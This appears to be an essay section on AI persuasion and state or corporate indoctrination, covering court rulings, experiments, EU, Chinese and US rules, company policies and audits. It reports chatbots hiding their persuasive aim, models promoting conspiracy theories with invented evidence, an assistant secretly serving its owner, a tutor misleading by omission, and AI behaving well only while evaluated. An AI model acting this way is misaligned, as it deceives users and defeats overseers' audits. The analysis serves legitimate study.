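The Supreme Court ended those bans in 1923. Three years earlier, Robert Meyer, a teacher at a Lutheran school in Nebraska, was teaching a ten-year-old to read Bible stories in German. State law forbade foreign-language lessons before pupils had finished eighth grade, and a court fined him $25. In *Meyer v. Nebraska*, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by seven votes to two. It held that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment included Meyer's right to teach German and the parents' right to hire him to do so. On the same day it overturned similar convictions in Iowa and Ohio. The Court accepted that states could require schools to teach in English and that legislators might reasonably want "a homogeneous people with American ideals", but it objected to the ban as a means to that end.

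Oregon's voters went further in 1922, approving a law backed by the Ku Klux Klan that required nearly all children aged 8 to 16 to attend public schools. An order of Catholic nuns and a military academy sued, and in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) the Court unanimously blocked the law before it took effect. The Court held that a state could not "standardize its children" by forcing them to accept teaching from public teachers only, though it could still inspect private schools and make them teach subjects essential to good citizenship.

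During the Second World War, West Virginia required every pupil to salute the flag. Schools expelled Jehovah's Witnesses who refused because they considered it idolatry, and officials threatened to send the children to reformatories. The US Supreme Court had upheld a similar rule in 1940, but reversed itself by six votes to three in *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943). Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official can "prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion". He added that schools could still try to inspire patriotism by teaching history and government.

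These rulings would probably stop an American state from making its AI tutor the only teacher a child may have, or from withholding the next lesson until a pupil typed a pledge. They would do little to stop a tutor from slightly praising the nation in every lesson, because pupils would not have to profess anything and their parents could choose another school. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Court sided with religious parents in Maryland who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using certain storybooks. Parents can read a storybook for themselves, but they cannot object to something an AI tutor told their child unless someone kept a record and showed it to them.

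European human rights law requires states to teach in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and forbids them to aim at indoctrination that disregards parents' convictions. The European Court of Human Rights set out this principle in *Kjeldsen v. Denmark* (1976), a case about compulsory sex education. It binds the state directly and does not depend on whether a person or an AI does the teaching. However, enforcement is slow, and a case can last longer than a child's time at primary school.

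### Labels, warnings and accuracy rules

Researchers have also tested ways to help users resist a chatbot while they are talking to it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in July 2026. The chatbot always argued for the policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to argue for the policy, persuade with facts and evidence, and hide that it was trying to persuade.

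Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 with the label, and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 percent of every group, including the one that saw no label, knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Those who read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but did not leave sooner.

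The experiment cannot show which part of the instructions mattered, and the researchers chose policies on which AI had been persuasive before. A real campaign might also lie about the instructions it gave its chatbot, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want any disclosure of them to be binding and open to audit.

A general warning may help protect people from AI persuasion even if they don't know the AI's exact instructions. Orchinik and Rand (September 2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that developers or users can prompt AI to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the AI argued about housing or one of fifteen other political questions. Warnings reduced its effect by 48 percent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 percent. Also telling some participants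 which side the AI would take made no clear difference.

The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. They reduced opinion change by only about 2 points out of 100. Neither team tested children, and both measured opinions straight after the conversation, when participants had just read the warning. Someone who sees the same warning every morning may soon ignore it.

Another approach is to restrict what the AI may say. In an experiment with 818 participants, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories to some of them using only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 points in an earlier experiment without that instruction. When the AI argued against conspiracy theories, the instruction made little difference. An accuracy rule can therefore weaken persuasion for false claims while leaving persuasion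 against them mostly intact, which a general warning may not do.

However, most conspiracy theories in these experiments were false. In about 15 percent of the conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of its usual effect by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context. National histories offer far more true material to select from than these theories do.

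Suppose a Belgian school's AI tutor teaches pupils about King Leopold II, who ruled the Congo as his private possession from 1885 to 1908. It tells them that a railway opened there during his rule, that his forces fought slave traders and that he gave Brussels grand parks and monuments. It leaves out the forced labour, the hostage-taking and the enormous number of deaths. A fact-checker checking each sentence would find no errors. If the conspiracy result carried over, an accuracy rule would remove about a third of this tutor's influence. But it might remove almost none, because the tutor's influence doesn't depend on false statements.

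*Artificial Influence* (2023) distinguishes a narrow form of truthfulness, which rules out false statements, from a broad form that also rules out misleading people with true ones. Only the broad form would rule out the lesson about Leopold. The broad form is harder to enforce because someone has to decide which facts a fair account must include.

Disclosure and warnings look more useful against such a story. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts, and Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned selective information. But a pupil who knows that a lesson is one-sided still does not know what it left out. Another account from a teacher, a rival textbook or a different AI would help more. No known experiment has tested any of these protections on a national narrative or measured whether they affect loyalty.

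Embarrassment might also limit the spread of false stories more than true ones. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post and say how likely they were to share it. People whom an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory were not much more willing to promote it publicly, but those who had heard the AI argue against the theory became far more willing to post against it. If believers stay quiet, nobody else learns how many there are, and the belief cannot become common knowledge. But few people would be embarrassed to repeat a true and flattering fact about their country.

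### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

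The ban applies to public authorities as well as companies, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. However, the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government might try to claim this exemption for a wartime morale campaign, but an ordinary school tutor would probably not qualify. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while each country decides whether and to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

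The requirement of significant harm is the main obstacle to using Article 5 against manufactured loyalty. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and places lawful persuasion outside the ban. A chatbot that exploited migrants' discontent to push them towards violence could be illegal. A tutor that made children fonder of their country would be much harder to challenge, as would Marta's assistant, which left her with new friends and more exercise.

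According to one passage in the guidelines, even accurate information can count as misleading under European consumer law if its presentation distorts a person's decision. This principle could help against selective histories, but regulators would still have to show significant harm, and the guidelines are not binding.

Article 5 gained two bans on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they do not fill this gap.

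Article 50, which took effect in August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains that amendments gave older systems more time to mark the content they generate, but did not delay the notice for chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a public authority that builds its own chatbot has the same duty, and notices for children must be easy for them to understand. Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime are exempt.

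Europe has therefore required the kind of notice that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The Commission also expects AI agents that deal with people on someone's behalf to disclose whom they represent. This could expose an agent canvassing for a party, but it would help Marta less, because her assistant officially works for her while secretly taking instructions from its owner.

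Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from Europe's separate rules on political advertising, which do not govern chatbots. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsors and, where they use personal data, to explain how their audience was chosen.

### Chinese and American rules

China regulates emotional attachment to AI more directly. Its rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued them, partly to protect users and national security, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The rules limit how models may behave and hold providers liable for violations, Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

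Providers must also assess the safety of their services and report to provincial internet regulators before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. A companion that could mobilise many people would therefore come to the state's attention early.

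These duties fall on providers, so they protect users from companies much better than from the state. The draft rules barred content that endangered national security or involved illegal religious activities (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). A regulator with such powers could stop a banned church from offering its members a chatbot, while allowing a chatbot that praised the government.

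The American rules on political neutrality apply to the AI models that the federal government buys. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into contracts.

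An agency that follows the order should not buy a slanted model, but its officials could still use a neutral one to write slanted messages. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, and a president can revoke it. Its example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to accept the current administration's idea of neutrality, perhaps even in the models it sells to other customers.

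An older rule comes closer to restricting the state's own persuasion. For decades, Congress has barred agencies from spending money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the Education Department had broken this rule by paying the commentator Armstrong Williams to promote its education policy without making sure the audience knew about the payment. A federal agency that secretly paid for favourable answers from a popular chatbot would probably break it too. The rule does not stop an agency from openly promoting its views.

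### What the companies promise

AI companies' own policies cover some of what the law leaves out. The table compares documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published between late 2024 and early 2026. Companies revise such rules often and can do so without anyone's permission.

| Company | How its models should behave | What customers may not do | Persuasion as a severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
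| OpenAI | Never steer users towards an agenda of the model's own, including by selective emphasis or omission | Use its services for political campaigning, lobbying or election interference | Stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to other policies |
| Anthropic | Never influence people by bypassing their reason, and treat political views even-handedly by default | Deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters for campaigns | Set no threshold for persuasion in its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy |
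| Google and Google DeepMind | Give a balanced account of disputed political topics unless the user asks for one view | Spread misleading claims about government or democratic processes in order to deceive | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 |

OpenAI has the strictest rule for political customers, banning even honest campaigning. Its instructions to its models also come closest to covering the lesson about Leopold, because they count selective emphasis as a way of steering people. But they forbid the model from pursuing its own agenda, which is different from teaching a ministry's curriculum when the ministry tells it to.

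Of the three, only Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a capability that could require special protections before release. Its threshold covers models that someone could use to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. An AI tutor that made pupils slightly more patriotic would fall far below that threshold.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, deals most directly with the abuse of power. It notes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of many others, whose work AI could do instead. It therefore tells Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, even if Anthropic asks. Finnish teachers provided a similar check when they blocked the Marxist course for ninth-graders. But a company can train a new model with different instructions faster than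 a ministry can retrain its teachers. The constitution also does not cover some of Anthropic's specialised models.

A ministry that openly used any of these companies' models to teach its approved national history would probably break none of the rules in the table. Marta's assistant would break all three companies' rules on how models should behave, but its owner would also be the person responsible for enforcing them.

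Models do not always follow their makers' principles. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues told four models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theories in 97 percent of conversations, xAI's Grok 4 in 94 percent and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 88 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 21 percent and usually argued against the theory, lowering belief by 14 points. Newer models have since replaced all four, but GPT-5.2's results show that a company can make a capable model resist such instructions.

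### Competition, audits and public control

Competition protects people best when they can see a problem and leave. If Marta learned what her assistant was doing, she could switch to another company's, and switching would be easier if she could take her calendar and six years of notes with her. But pupils cannot leave a tutor their school requires. Competition also makes slanted AI easier to find for families and factions that want it, as the example of Arden and Brell suggested.

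Competition can also weaken protections that depend on companies refusing customers. Suppose there are ten providers, and each has an 80 percent chance of turning away a party that wants a deceptive chatbot. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11, or about 11 percent

If any provider accepts, the party gets its chatbot. *Artificial Influence* adds that restrictions on companies' services do little once anyone can download a model and run it privately. It also argues that a complete ban on persuasive AI would either cover a large share of all AI or leave many loopholes, since almost anything can persuade someone.

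Outside audits can reveal what individual users would miss. An auditor might ask a model to write an essay for each side of a dispute and compare the essays' quality. Anthropic ran a test like this in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints. It scored Claude Opus 4.1 as even-handed in 95 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic was grading its own product, but it published the test so that others could repeat it.

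Slant that affects all users is fairly easy to find. If a model slants 2 percent of its answers at random, an auditor who can recognise the slant has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example in 149 answers:

1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95

Slant aimed at particular users is much harder to find. Marta's assistant based its approach on six years of her records, so an auditor with a new account would see an ordinary assistant. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 also describe AI that learns to recognise an evaluation and behaves well until it ends. To detect either problem, auditors would need the company's internal instructions, its training records and real conversations that users had agreed to share. They would also need to check for omissions, for example by comparing Marta's morning summaries with the day's newspapers.

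When the state provides the AI, as in a school, a company's rivals and auditors may have no access to it. Just as governments publish lists of approved textbooks, a ministry could publish its AI tutor's full instructions and keep every earlier version. Teachers and parents could then check what the tutor was supposed to teach. This would not reveal every conversation, but it would make a secret agenda harder to hide, because the tutor's behaviour would have to be consistent with the published instructions.

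Someone independent of the government should also be able to change those instructions. Germany has long faced this problem with public broadcasting, and in 2014 its Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state may hold no more than a third of the seats on the bodies supervising ZDF, a national television channel. A board chosen in the same way could supervise a school's AI tutor without giving the ruling party control of it.

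Such safeguards last only as long as the government respects them. In January 2016 a new Polish law let the treasury minister appoint the heads of public television and radio, and supporters of the governing party soon ran both. A government that took over an AI tutor used in schools in the same way could change every pupil's lessons overnight.

### The cost to civic education

Democracies need some loyalty too. A party that loses an election has to hand over power, and taxpayers have to support strangers. Schools try to teach children why they should accept these obligations. A law that treated every attempt to create attachment as manipulation would prevent schools from doing this, but it wouldn't stop an extremist group with a downloaded model.

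Disclosure also hurts honest campaigns. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of political outreach. Respondents thought worse of outreach when it aimed to persuade rather than inform, and when it used an AI chatbot rather than a human campaigner. Both features also reduced trust in the organisation responsible. A health ministry that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might therefore lose more trust than one that hid its chatbot.

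This is a good reason not to ban persuasion, but a weaker reason to keep its purpose secret. People who become more critical once they know what a message is for are using the judgment that civic education should develop. The penalty in the first experiment may also have been unusually large, because participants learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. A school that openly taught children to value democracy would have no such instruction to disclose.

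Some countries already have rules that permit civic education and forbid indoctrination. Under the Beutelsbach Consensus, which German educators drew up in 1976, teachers may not overwhelm pupils with an opinion. They must present issues that are controversial in politics and scholarship as controversial, and help pupils work out their own interests. English law forbids schools from promoting partisan political views and requires them to offer a balanced account of political issues.

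An AI tutor could follow the same rules. It could tell pupils that a lesson is meant to make them value free elections, argue the case and then help them argue against it. It could describe the railway in Leopold's Congo along with the people his regime forced to work there. But somebody would still have to decide which questions are controversial, and a government could declare its nation's founding story settled. Pupils would then depend on a teacher, a parent or another chatbot to tell them that people disagree.
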